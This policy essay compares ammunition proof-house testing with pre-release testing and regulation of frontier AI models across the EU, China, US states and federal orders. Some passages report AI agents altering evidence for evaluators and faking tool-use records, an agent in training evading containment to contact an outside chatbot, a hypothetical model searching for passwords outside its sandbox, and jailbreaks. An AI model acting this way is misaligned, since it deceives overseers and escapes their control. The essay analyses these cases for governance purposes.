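American makers follow SAAMI's standards voluntarily, and the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission has no authority over ammunition. The main legal pressure comes from lawsuits. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but an injured shooter can still sue over a defective cartridge. American law therefore makes roughly the same distinction as C.I.P. between a cartridge that fails and one that works as intended but is used in a crime.

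American recalls depend on lot numbers too. Winchester's *Product warning and recall notice* covers three lots of .38 Special cartridges that may contain incorrect powder charges, and explains where to find the lot number on the carton. It warns that an excessive charge could seriously injure or kill the shooter or bystanders, and offers to collect the ammunition for free. Magtech recalled one lot of 9 mm Luger because a few cartridges might contain no powder, which can leave a bullet stuck in the barrel.

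A compulsory lot test might not have caught either fault. If one cartridge in 1,000 had no powder, a pressure test of 30 cartridges would miss the problem 97% of the time. Countries with compulsory testing therefore still need a way to recall ammunition.

The United States has some history of compulsory testing. In 1805 Massachusetts required makers to have their muskets and pistols proved, on the ground that unsafe guns could endanger citizens' lives. Under the law, which Clark (2024) describes in *“Proven” Safety Regulations*, a prover tested each barrel, then stamped it with their initials, the year, a P and an M. Anyone who made a gun without this stamp faced a fine of ten dollars, and forging the stamp was a crime. The law exempted the federal armoury at Springfield and guns made under federal contracts.

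The provers were mostly local gunsmiths, and some were large manufacturers. Luke Harrington, who helped run a gun factory in Millbury, was also the prover for Worcester County. At least one musket from 1827 still bears his stamp. A C.I.P. proof house separates makers from provers more strictly, because it lets makers test ammunition lots but not prove their own guns.

In 1809 Massachusetts added a law closer to ammunition control. Inspectors checked the ingredients of gunpowder and tested whether a charge could throw a twelve-pound shot at least 75 yards, then marked each cask as passed or failed. New Jersey had required gunpowder inspection as early as 1776, and Pennsylvania had done so in 1795.

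Massachusetts repealed its proving law in 1881, after 76 years. Clark, who works for a gun control group, argues that the law is a precedent for modern safety rules, a question that American courts are still disputing. The appointments and surviving stamps are good evidence that officials applied the law, but they don't show whether fewer guns burst.

### Does compulsion make ammunition safer?

No published figures seem to allow a fair comparison of injuries under the European and American systems. Comparing recall counts would be misleading, because a country that looks harder for faults will find more of them. A low count could therefore reflect either careful manufacturing or little checking.

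Injury figures would be better, but only if they separated injuries caused by defective factory cartridges from those caused by home-loaded cartridges, blocked barrels, worn guns and deliberate shootings. Researchers would also need to know how many cartridges people fired. Americans probably fire far more than Europeans, so they could have more accidents even if each cartridge were safer.

Trade further complicates the comparison. In March 2026 the Birmingham Proof House approved two .22 calibres from CCI/Speer, an Idaho manufacturer, according to a letter the proof house's deputy proof master sent to C.I.P. (Perry, 2026). If CCI/Speer uses the same machines and checks for ammunition it sells to Americans, those customers benefit from European rules even though the rules don't legally protect them.

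Countries that join C.I.P. offer a better test. Portugal and Serbia joined in 2025, so researchers could compare injuries there before and after the change, with a country whose rules didn't change as the control. If one cartridge in 10 million injured someone before the change, researchers would need records covering about 450 million cartridges in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the injury rate.

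Researchers could run a cheaper study by buying ammunition lots from shops in member and non-member countries and testing them all on the same equipment. This would show whether compulsory testing leads to more uniform cartridges and fewer lots that exceed their limits, but not how many injuries it prevents.

Until someone does this work, supporters of compulsory AI testing can't cite ammunition control as a proven success. They can reasonably argue that ammunition control stops some bad lots before anyone fires them, whereas a lawsuit begins after an injury. But American makers also have strong reasons to test, and nobody knows how much safety the legal duty adds.

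### Withdrawing an AI model

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it much faster than a factory can recall cartridges, because the model stays on the developer's computers and customers only send requests to it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company says it began restoring the previous version three days later and finished in about a day.

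Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. A shop that withdraws one lot of cartridges can sell others, but a flaw in a model affects every copy, and a hospital that depends on the model may have no replacement ready. A patch changes the approved product, so requiring a test before every change would delay urgent repairs. A regulator could let the developer apply the patch immediately and test it within a few days, much as C.I.P. allows an emergency withdrawal before the counter-test.

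Relabelling also has an AI counterpart. A developer could remove a model's most dangerous tools or limit the model to vetted customers instead of withdrawing it entirely, but only while the developer controls access to it.

Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The developer can delete the original file and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it usually has no list of everyone who holds a copy, and each holder can make more. A bad lot of cartridges shrinks as people fire them, whereas weights can be used indefinitely, although they may lose their appeal as better models appear. A regulator therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence before a developer releases open weights than before it launches a hosted model.

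In June 2026, the United States ordered the emergency withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a jailbreak, without a counter-test. The report may have been sound, but a company can gain from a competitor's suspension. An official counter-test with a published result would have shown whether the flaw justified the order and allowed other developers to check their own models for the same flaw.

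The order also reached much further than a C.I.P. emergency measure. When a German authority orders an ammunition lot off the German market, Spanish shops may keep selling it until Spain or the responsible proof house acts. But a government with power over the company that hosts a model can cut off customers in every country at once, including countries whose own testers see no danger.

### Reporting flaws and incidents

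Someone who buys a box of cartridges can have it tested without asking the maker. A researcher who probes an AI model through a customer account may break the company's terms of use and risk losing the account or facing legal action. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose three remedies:

- a standard form for flaw reports, with rules of conduct for researchers, so that companies can reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is
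- disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, in which companies invite outsiders to report flaws and promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules
- a shared system for passing reports to every company and organisation that a flaw may affect

The shared system would serve a similar purpose to C.I.P.'s bureau, and AI developers may need it more than ammunition makers do because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, jailbreaks and other flaws can transfer between different companies' models. A faulty powder charge in an Italian factory, by contrast, gives little reason to suspect cartridges from a Czech one.

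Publishing test failures is riskier for AI than for ammunition. C.I.P. can post notice of a failed lot on its website because the information helps shooters avoid it and is of little use to anyone else. Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers until developers fix the flaw. An AI authority would have to notify affected companies privately, then publish the details after a fixed period so that they didn't stay secret permanently.

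These proposals would help a good report reach the right people, but they don't create an official body to settle disputes. If a researcher says a flaw is serious and the developer disagrees, nobody has the proof house's power to repeat the test and order a withdrawal.

Incident reporting is more developed, at least in its written rules. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and signatories of the EU code accept deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But a company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only when it searched its records after OpenAI's incident. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on press reports, so they are likely to miss events that never become news.

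AI incidents are also harder to trace. A spent cartridge case carries its maker's mark, but the victim of an attack by an AI agent may have no way to tell which model was responsible. Developers could keep logs of what their agents do and check them when a victim comes forward. This doesn't work when someone runs downloaded weights, because that person controls the records.

### Recognising another country's test

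Under C.I.P.'s rules, guns and ammunition go to the proof house in the country where the maker is based or, if they come from outside C.I.P., in the first member state they enter. CCI/Speer's approval in Birmingham therefore counts in Germany and Spain too. Bosnia and Herzegovina is not a member either, but in 2019 the Hungarian proof house let Pobjeda Technology, a maker there, put the proof house's mark on 7.65 mm Browning cartridges. The authorisation, signed by Kalamár (2019), lasts only while the company meets the conditions in its contract.

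A foreign maker can look for a convenient country of entry, but it will face the same pressure limits everywhere. A maker may also move from one proof house to another, but the 2024 rules require it to inform both, and the two houses must agree with the maker on what happens to existing stock.

The closest AI equivalent to C.I.P. is the international network of AI institutes behind the joint testing exercises. Its members have not committed to accepting each other's results. Mutual recognition would be premature for tests like the Singapore–Korea office tasks, where the two institutes disagreed about which model was the most reliable. Their results on protecting sensitive data agreed more closely, so recognition could begin there.

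Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

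Independent checks and disclosure would give governments something to build on, but recognition needs more detailed commitments. The text of the 1969 Convention, which the Chambre des Représentants printed in full, includes these:

- C.I.P. chooses the standard instruments and tests.
- Member states send C.I.P. their proof laws, and it checks whether they comply.
- C.I.P. publishes a table of the marks that qualify, and every member must recognise them.
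- C.I.P. can remove a country's marks from the table. That country has no vote on the matter and, unlike with other decisions, no veto.

The last power is especially important, because a country that promises to accept foreign tests needs protection if a foreign tester becomes careless. C.I.P. stopped recognising the marks of the Kragujevac proof house in September 1992, although the reason was the break-up of Yugoslavia rather than poor testing. C.I.P. also made recognition depend on carrying out the required controls. A member that used its right to delay ammunition control for three years counted as a non-member for ammunition during the delay, so its cartridges had to go through the checks for imports.

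Political rivals can reach such an agreement. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and East Germany joined the Convention in the 1970s, alongside West Germany and France, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record. But the Convention did not cover weapons of war, and a hunting cartridge contains few secrets that a rival government would want. Frontier models have military uses, and a thorough test may require access to a model without its safeguards. The United States and China are unlikely to give each other's testers that access soon.

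Governments could still recognise each other's tests for hijacking or everyday errors, which reveal less about a model's most dangerous abilities. But they would first have to create an approval worth recognising. When the first four countries signed the 1914 convention, their proof houses were already stamping guns that had passed. CAISI and UK AISI publish findings, but neither issues a pass that a developer needs before selling a model.

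## What the law requires before an AI model is released

China is the only large AI power whose rules set numerical pass marks for a chatbot before a company offers it to the public. The European Union makes developers test their most capable models, but at first each company decides whether its results are good enough. Three American states have passed laws that make developers publish safety plans and keep to them. Congress has not required any test, but in June 2026 the US government cut off one company's newest models and persuaded another to limit its own.

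### The rules in force

| Jurisdiction | Who must test | Must an outsider take part? | What counts as failure | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.I.P. states (ammunition) | proof house for each type, usually the maker for each lot | yes | pressure above a printed limit, or a critical defect | proof house |
| China | provider of a public AI service | no outside tester, but the regulator reviews the filing | too many bad answers or wrong refusals | Cyberspace Administration |
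| EU | developer of a model with systemic risk | not under the AI Act, but normally under the code of practice | risk above the company's own criteria | European Commission, by order |
| California | large frontier developer, under its own framework | no | breach of its own framework | nobody |
| New York, from January 2027 | large frontier developer, under its own framework | no | breach of its own framework | nobody |
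| Illinois | large frontier developer, under its own framework | yes, for a yearly audit | breach of its own framework | nobody |
| US federal government | nobody | no | no published standard | no licensing power, but officials have used export controls |

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people to assess the service's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire a tester, using the pass marks in the national standard. In practice a company completes the filing before it opens the service, so the regulator can prevent the launch by refusing the filing. Like an ammunition maker, the company tests its own product against published limits, and an official body checks the result. But the test mostly covers the content of answers,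 and the measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public.

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The company doesn't need a certificate before release. If it has signed the code of practice, it must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, and can evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A proof house has a similar power over a bad lot of ammunition but, unlike the Commission, it also approves each type before sale.

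Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), it was the first American law focused on the safety of frontier models, and 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are based in California. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistle-blowers. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose what part outsiders played in them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, but it can't block a model's release. A company that follows a weak framework still complies. Under such a law, an ammunition maker would set its own pressure limit (Pmax) and be fined only for exceeding it.

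California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill in 2024, objecting that it set strict standards based on a model's size without considering whether the model would be used in a risky setting. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI models.

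Neither law requires a developer to hire one of these organisations. Under the final text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company needs an audit to develop, deploy or operate a model in California. Earlier versions included a proposed safety commission and plans for minimum standards, but amendments of 24 August removed both. BSA, a software industry association that opposed the bill, welcomed those amendments. California will therefore have qualified testers by about 2028, but no test that a model must pass.

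New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text omits that ban. New York also dropped a requirement for independent audits after heavy lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

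Illinois kept its requirement that an outsider check every year whether each large developer follows its own framework. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if severe harm is imminent, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. Trade groups called the audits premature because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or accepted safety standards, but Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. The objection about standards had some merit, but an auditor can check whether a company followed its framework without knowing whether the framework was strong enough.

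CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice had become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this outcome, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. C.I.P. had the same difficulty with its 1914 treaty and solved it by moving the numbers into tables that delegates could amend, whereas the American states let companies set their own.

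### How Washington came to restrict two companies' models

Federal testing of AI models was formally voluntary at the start of 2026 and remains so. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that later that month the White House prepared an executive order on AI security and invited leading AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it. President Trump said he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

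He signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable changes from the May draft. The signed order cut the maximum time the government could have with a model from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials to be consulted.

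The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up the programme. It works like this:

- Officials develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model".
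- A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose the partners who receive the model early.

The threshold decides which models the government wants to see, not which ones are too dangerous to release. A model can't fail this test, because the only consequence of a high score is an invitation to share the model. The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. Section 3(c) also states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

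Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued its export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and American officials had triggered the directive. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 with restricted access and released it publicly in July. By 20 August the government had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic.

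CAISI seems to have been ill-equipped to advise on any of this. A new director with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic lost the job within days of starting. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not even communicate with other agencies. Both details come from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI.

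### Was this licensing?

Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written that June, that the order had created a licence that was called voluntary but was compulsory in practice. He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting one. He expected that, until officials had a standard that reassured them, they would refuse any company's request to release a model as capable as Mythos to the general public.

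The order's wording doesn't support Ball, since it rules out licensing. The government also stopped Fable 5 with export controls, which it could have used without the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray was more cautious than Ball. Its paper *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the programme as voluntary in form but backed by substantial new machinery for reviewing models before release.

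OpenAI's conduct is better evidence for Ball. No law required the company to keep GPT-5.6 from the public, but it had just seen the government cut off a rival's customers around the world, so a request from the same government was hard to refuse. Two cases in one month are not many, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for a cautious release. Still, a company planning a launch that summer had to assume it needed official consent.

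Ball's prediction of constant refusals was wrong. GPT-5.6 went on general sale within weeks, Fable 5 returned, and both companies have since released more capable models. Officials were evidently willing to approve releases, but nobody outside the government can tell what persuaded them, so the next developer learns nothing from the earlier approvals.

Ball's argument is strongest here, where the contrast with ammunition is greatest. An ammunition maker can look up every pressure limit, the method of measurement and the conditions for a retest, and can run the whole test in its own factory before officials arrive. Anthropic had no published score to stay below, no stated fix that would end the suspension and no deadline for the officials' decision.

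There is some reason to keep the test tasks secret, since developers could train their models on published ones. But officials could still publish what kind of ability would lead to a restriction, how long a review may last, and how a company can show that it has fixed a fault.

The government had a veto over Anthropic and OpenAI, but no licensing system, which would have included an application, criteria and a certificate. A licence restricts everyone else but also protects its holder. An ammunition maker with a valid mark may sell its cartridges in sixteen countries until a proof house finds something wrong with them. Fable 5 went through safety evaluations before its release, but cooperating with the testers gave Anthropic no such protection.

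### Bills that would change this

Several proposals would replace this arrangement, though none had become law by early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Under the bill, an outside auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, its first support for a federal requirement for outside assessment. Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a release whether the model should go ahead. The Secretary's power to withdraw a dangerous model resembles C.I.P.'s emergency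 measures rather than a type approval.

Three senators have been negotiating a bill that might fill that gap: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people familiar with the talks. The draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how strong the blocking power should be.

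The right to go to court would be a real improvement on the Fable order, but a judge needs a standard to apply. If the law only lets officials block an "unsafe" model, the court will probably defer to them on the technical question and check little more than whether they followed a fair procedure. With a published threshold, the company could argue about whether its model had crossed it.

Massachusetts could act sooner than Congress. On 24 July, its Senate added Section 164 to an economic development bill (Massachusetts Legislature, *Amendment S.3228*, 2026). The section would require the largest developers to hire outsiders to test their models for catastrophic risk every four months. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposed safeguards as the strictest of any state.

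*Senate No. 3224*, an amendment from the same debate in the Massachusetts Legislature, would require a developer to update its risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. This would not limit the risk itself, but it would let a regulator reject a report that consisted only of assurances, much as a proof house can reject a test record that lacks the individual pressures.

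The measure may well fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The House version, which has no AI provisions, passed by 148 votes to 2, and the two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that they must agree by 5 January, when the session ends and unfinished bills lapse. On 3 December the talks were still stuck, and a leading negotiator said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in conference.

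Developers are divided over the Massachusetts bill. Anthropic supports it, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports, while OpenAI wants the state to copy Illinois's yearly audits. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), Google objects that companies couldn't know whether they had complied, because no testing standards exist yet. Until common standards exist, a state could test provisionally against a developer's own thresholds, as proof houses do with a new calibre.

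The most ambitious plan comes from Dario Amodei, whose company would have to live with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law for frontier developers that would include:

- compulsory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one

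Amodei opposes a general pause. The other bills contain nothing like the waiting period, which would restrict a developer's own use of a model rather than its sale. No proof house has a similar rule, because a cartridge can't help design a stronger one. A law could easily set the length of the wait, but someone would still have to decide which models count as "much stronger". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture.

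### What a pass would prove

Sexton, writing for Third Way, argues that testing should be compulsory, partly because the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. A developer that volunteers for testing can also later withdraw. Sexton wants an independent evaluation to determine whether each new frontier model is safe to release, with a ban on those that fail.

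Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, argues in *Certified Uncertain* that a finite set of tests can't show how a changing system will behave with every user, tool and prompt. He says much of the necessary knowledge emerges only after release, when people use the model in ways nobody planned. The attack on Hugging Face is the best example. Some of OpenAI's agents looked into altering the evidence their evaluators would see. Outside investigators found successfully faked records of tool use in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and a certificate based on such records could be worse than no certificate.

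Ammunition approval has never met Depp's standard either, since a batch can pass with a few dangerous cartridges in it. The test is still useful because it catches batches that are badly loaded throughout. Similarly, an AI test that missed rare failures could still catch a model that obeys almost every openly malicious request, such as the DeepSeek model that CAISI tested in 2025.

Depp prefers the way drug factories control quality, by designing the process well, validating it and monitoring it continually, on the principle that quality can't be tested into a finished product. That is good advice, and the law can compel it. As Depp acknowledges, enforceable American rules already require drug makers to validate their processes. C.I.P. likewise combines type approval with lot tests, factory inspections and withdrawals. A legislature could demand both continuous monitoring and a test before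 release, so that if one were weak, the other would still offer some protection.

The danger of false confidence is harder to answer. Customers and courts might read "approved" as "safe for anything". Depp shows how this happened with medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a device before sale barred patients from suing over its approved design and labelling. But in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue a drug maker because the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the regulator. If courts treated an AI licence like device approval, an injured person could be left with no one to sue.

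Legislators can prevent that if they anticipate it. California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm, and requires the state to say that its criteria do not endorse any model. A regulator could also make the approval narrower. The mark on a box of cartridges covers pressure, dimensions and function, and few people take it to mean that shooting is harmless. Customers could hardly mistake a label such as "Tested for help with cyberattacks in October 2026" for a guarantee about medical advice, as they might with "safe".

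### Delay and the advantage of size

Ball explains that developers fear even a short wait because they earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up and push prices down. If a model stays ahead for four months, a 30-day review that begins only when the model is ready would use up a quarter of that time, and the 90 days in the May draft would have used up three-quarters.

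The loss would be smaller if officials tested the model while the company was finishing its own checks. A law could also set a deadline after which the company may go ahead unless the regulator objects. Rivals under the same law would also have to wait, though developers outside its reach would not. Sexton accepts that delay is a serious risk with a government tester, noting that agencies like the FDA can take years or even decades. He proposes making decisions to block or release a model time-limited and reversible where possible. But under a deadline, a regulator without enough staff would either let models through unexamined or object to everything to gain time.

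Ball also objects to delay on the grounds that safeguards improve through use. Anthropic released Fable with very tight restrictions, and only use by large numbers of real customers could have shown which restrictions were unnecessary. This is true, but a company can learn a good deal from a staged release. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first, giving them time to repair their systems before the public, and therefore attackers, gained access.

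Opponents also warn that compulsory testing before release would protect established companies. Depp points out that a large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over billions of dollars in revenue, while a start-up or an open-weight project can't. Large firms can also place their experts on the committees that write the standards. Gunmaking offers some support for this worry, since industry representatives sit on C.I.P.'s national delegations.

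A high threshold would answer much of the objection. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the Senate draft would cover. A start-up with a weaker model would not have to file anything. It would bear the cost only once its model became comparably dangerous, and the public's interest in a test is then the same whoever built the model. In the Massachusetts dispute, two of the three companies also oppose the strictest proposal, which doesn't fit a simple account of big companies seeking protection. But as costs fall, small companies and volunteers will eventually be able to build models as capable as today's best. A regulator that keeps the same threshold will then have to test far more models, from developers with far less money.

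Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, points to the cost of the tests, citing METR's $400,000 worth of AI use at OpenAI. That sum would cripple a volunteer project but is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. METR was also reconstructing an attack, which is more work than many release tests would require.

### Models from outside the country

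Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that release tests are unlikely to work because the risks are too broad, the uses are too flexible and the technology changes too fast. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant by satellite, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that found the rules intolerable could move abroad or publish its model's weights.

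The proof-house system doesn't depend on finding every factory, because C.I.P. countries control the point of sale. Even an American maker such as CCI/Speer needs their approval to reach European customers. A large AI company also needs customers in rich countries, and moving its headquarters wouldn't free it from a law that applied to every model on sale there. The EU and China already write their rules this way.

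Control of sales works less well against misuse, the danger that most concerns governments. A hunter who buys unapproved ammunition abroad mainly endangers himself, but a criminal who downloads an unapproved model abroad can use it to attack a hospital in a country that banned the model. Koonin is right that no national testing requirement can prevent this, and that slowing only Western developers might leave others in the lead. Amodei's first essay in the same series tried to deal with China directly. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* summarises his proposal as export controls on chips combined with an agreement that bans certain dangerous uses and requires testing.

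The objection is weaker while the most capable models come from a few companies that keep their weights private. A United States law requiring tests before release would then cover most of those models, and even a few months' notice of a new ability would let hospitals and banks fix their software before an open-weight model with the same ability appeared.

Koonin proposes that frontier developers keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, which a designated government body could read in confidence. Officials could require changes before a problem became a public crisis. The records would cover models in internal use, which a release test would miss. Koonin admits that record-keeping can turn into "compliance theater". A proof house guards against that by firing some of the cartridges itself, but a body that could only read documents would have no such check.

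### Political discretion

Depp distrusts compulsory approval before release because officials and organised interests will shape it for their own ends, and warns that even the voluntary programme in the June order could become a checkpoint. Third Way, on the opposite side of the debate, has the same fear. Sexton judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5 and asked whether a jailbreak of that model would have brought a similar order. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Nobody has shown that this dispute influenced the decision, but because the government published no criteria, neither Anthropic nor officials could show whether the company had been treated fairly.

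A statute could make abuse harder by requiring the same test for every model above a threshold, written reasons, an expiry date for each order and a right of appeal. C.I.P. delegates set the limits but don't judge individual lots, a further protection that no American bill copies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would both decide how much risk was too much and sign the order against a named company.

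None of this would stop a president from using export controls again. Congress would have to limit that power too, and it is usually reluctant to do so on matters of national security. But opponents of a licensing law can't rely on its absence for protection, because the government suspended Fable 5 ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models.

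## What can replace a pass mark

A regulator can control a model's release even without an agreed limit on dangerous abilities. It can make the developer argue in writing that the release is safe, send auditors to see how the company works, or let vetted customers use the model before everyone else, and each method reveals different faults.

To compare them, imagine a model called Locksmith. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes its "Critical" level of cyber ability in much the same way, and the company's Astra model reached that level in September 2026. Locksmith's developer wants to sell it to the public, with filters that block requests for help with attacks. But there are four problems that nobody at the company has noticed:

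- A jailbreak that anyone can find online still gets past the filters.
- On jobs lasting several hours, Locksmith sometimes looks for passwords outside its sandbox.
- A former contractor can still log in to the server that stores the weights.
- A security firm that plans to apply for unfiltered access lets forty employees share one account.

### A written argument for release

In a safety case, the developer makes a claim about risk, explains why it follows from smaller claims, and supports those with evidence. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases formally since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). An ammunition maker only has to show that its cartridges meet C.I.P.'s limit. An AI developer writing a safety case may also have to propose a limit, so the reviewer must judge that limit as well as the evidence.

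*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example in which a company, RobotCorp, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 as a coding agent. The example's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Trials alone could not establish this, because it would take about 30,000 three-month trials without any harm.

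The developer therefore has to build the claim from parts. Suppose the agent can do harm only by getting past both a filter and a monitor, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if the monitor misses a tenth of the actions that get past the filter, the combined rate is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. The RobotCorp case makes room for such doubts through "warrants", which record what each step depends on, and "defeaters", which record what could overturn a claim.

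The reviewer must also decide whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough. If 1,000 companies each ran an agent at that limit for a year, the chance of unacceptable harm at at least one of them would be about a third.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, contains much of the material for a safety case, although it covers the company's general approach rather than a particular model. Its underlying claim is that OpenAI can train, use and release frontier models without serious harm, based on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff.

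Some of the evidence comes from the incident of 20 September, described in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Containment failed when an agent in training got around its restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system worked and detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The response was slow, however, as staff took two and a half hours to stop the work.

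OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Its system also stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop matters more, because a faster halt would help little if people still took two hours to give the order.

A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide and a board committee oversees the decision, so the company judges its own safety argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation, which would mean that someone outside the company also judged the argument.

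An experienced reviewer of Locksmith's safety case would ask how the model behaves on long jobs, but a less experienced one might not. To answer the question, the developer would have to run some long jobs, which would probably reveal the password searches. The developer would also write, in good faith, that only authorised staff can reach the weights, and a reviewer who saw only the document would have little reason to doubt it. The old jailbreak would appear in the evidence only if the developer's testers had tried it.

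Updates are another difficulty, because the RobotCorp claim covers any changes to the agent over the next three months. The developer can't test versions that nobody has built yet, so the argument must rest on how the company handles updates, and a reviewer has to examine the company to check that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast.

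### Auditing the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. Some of the risks they describe do not depend on a model's properties. A foreign government might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check.

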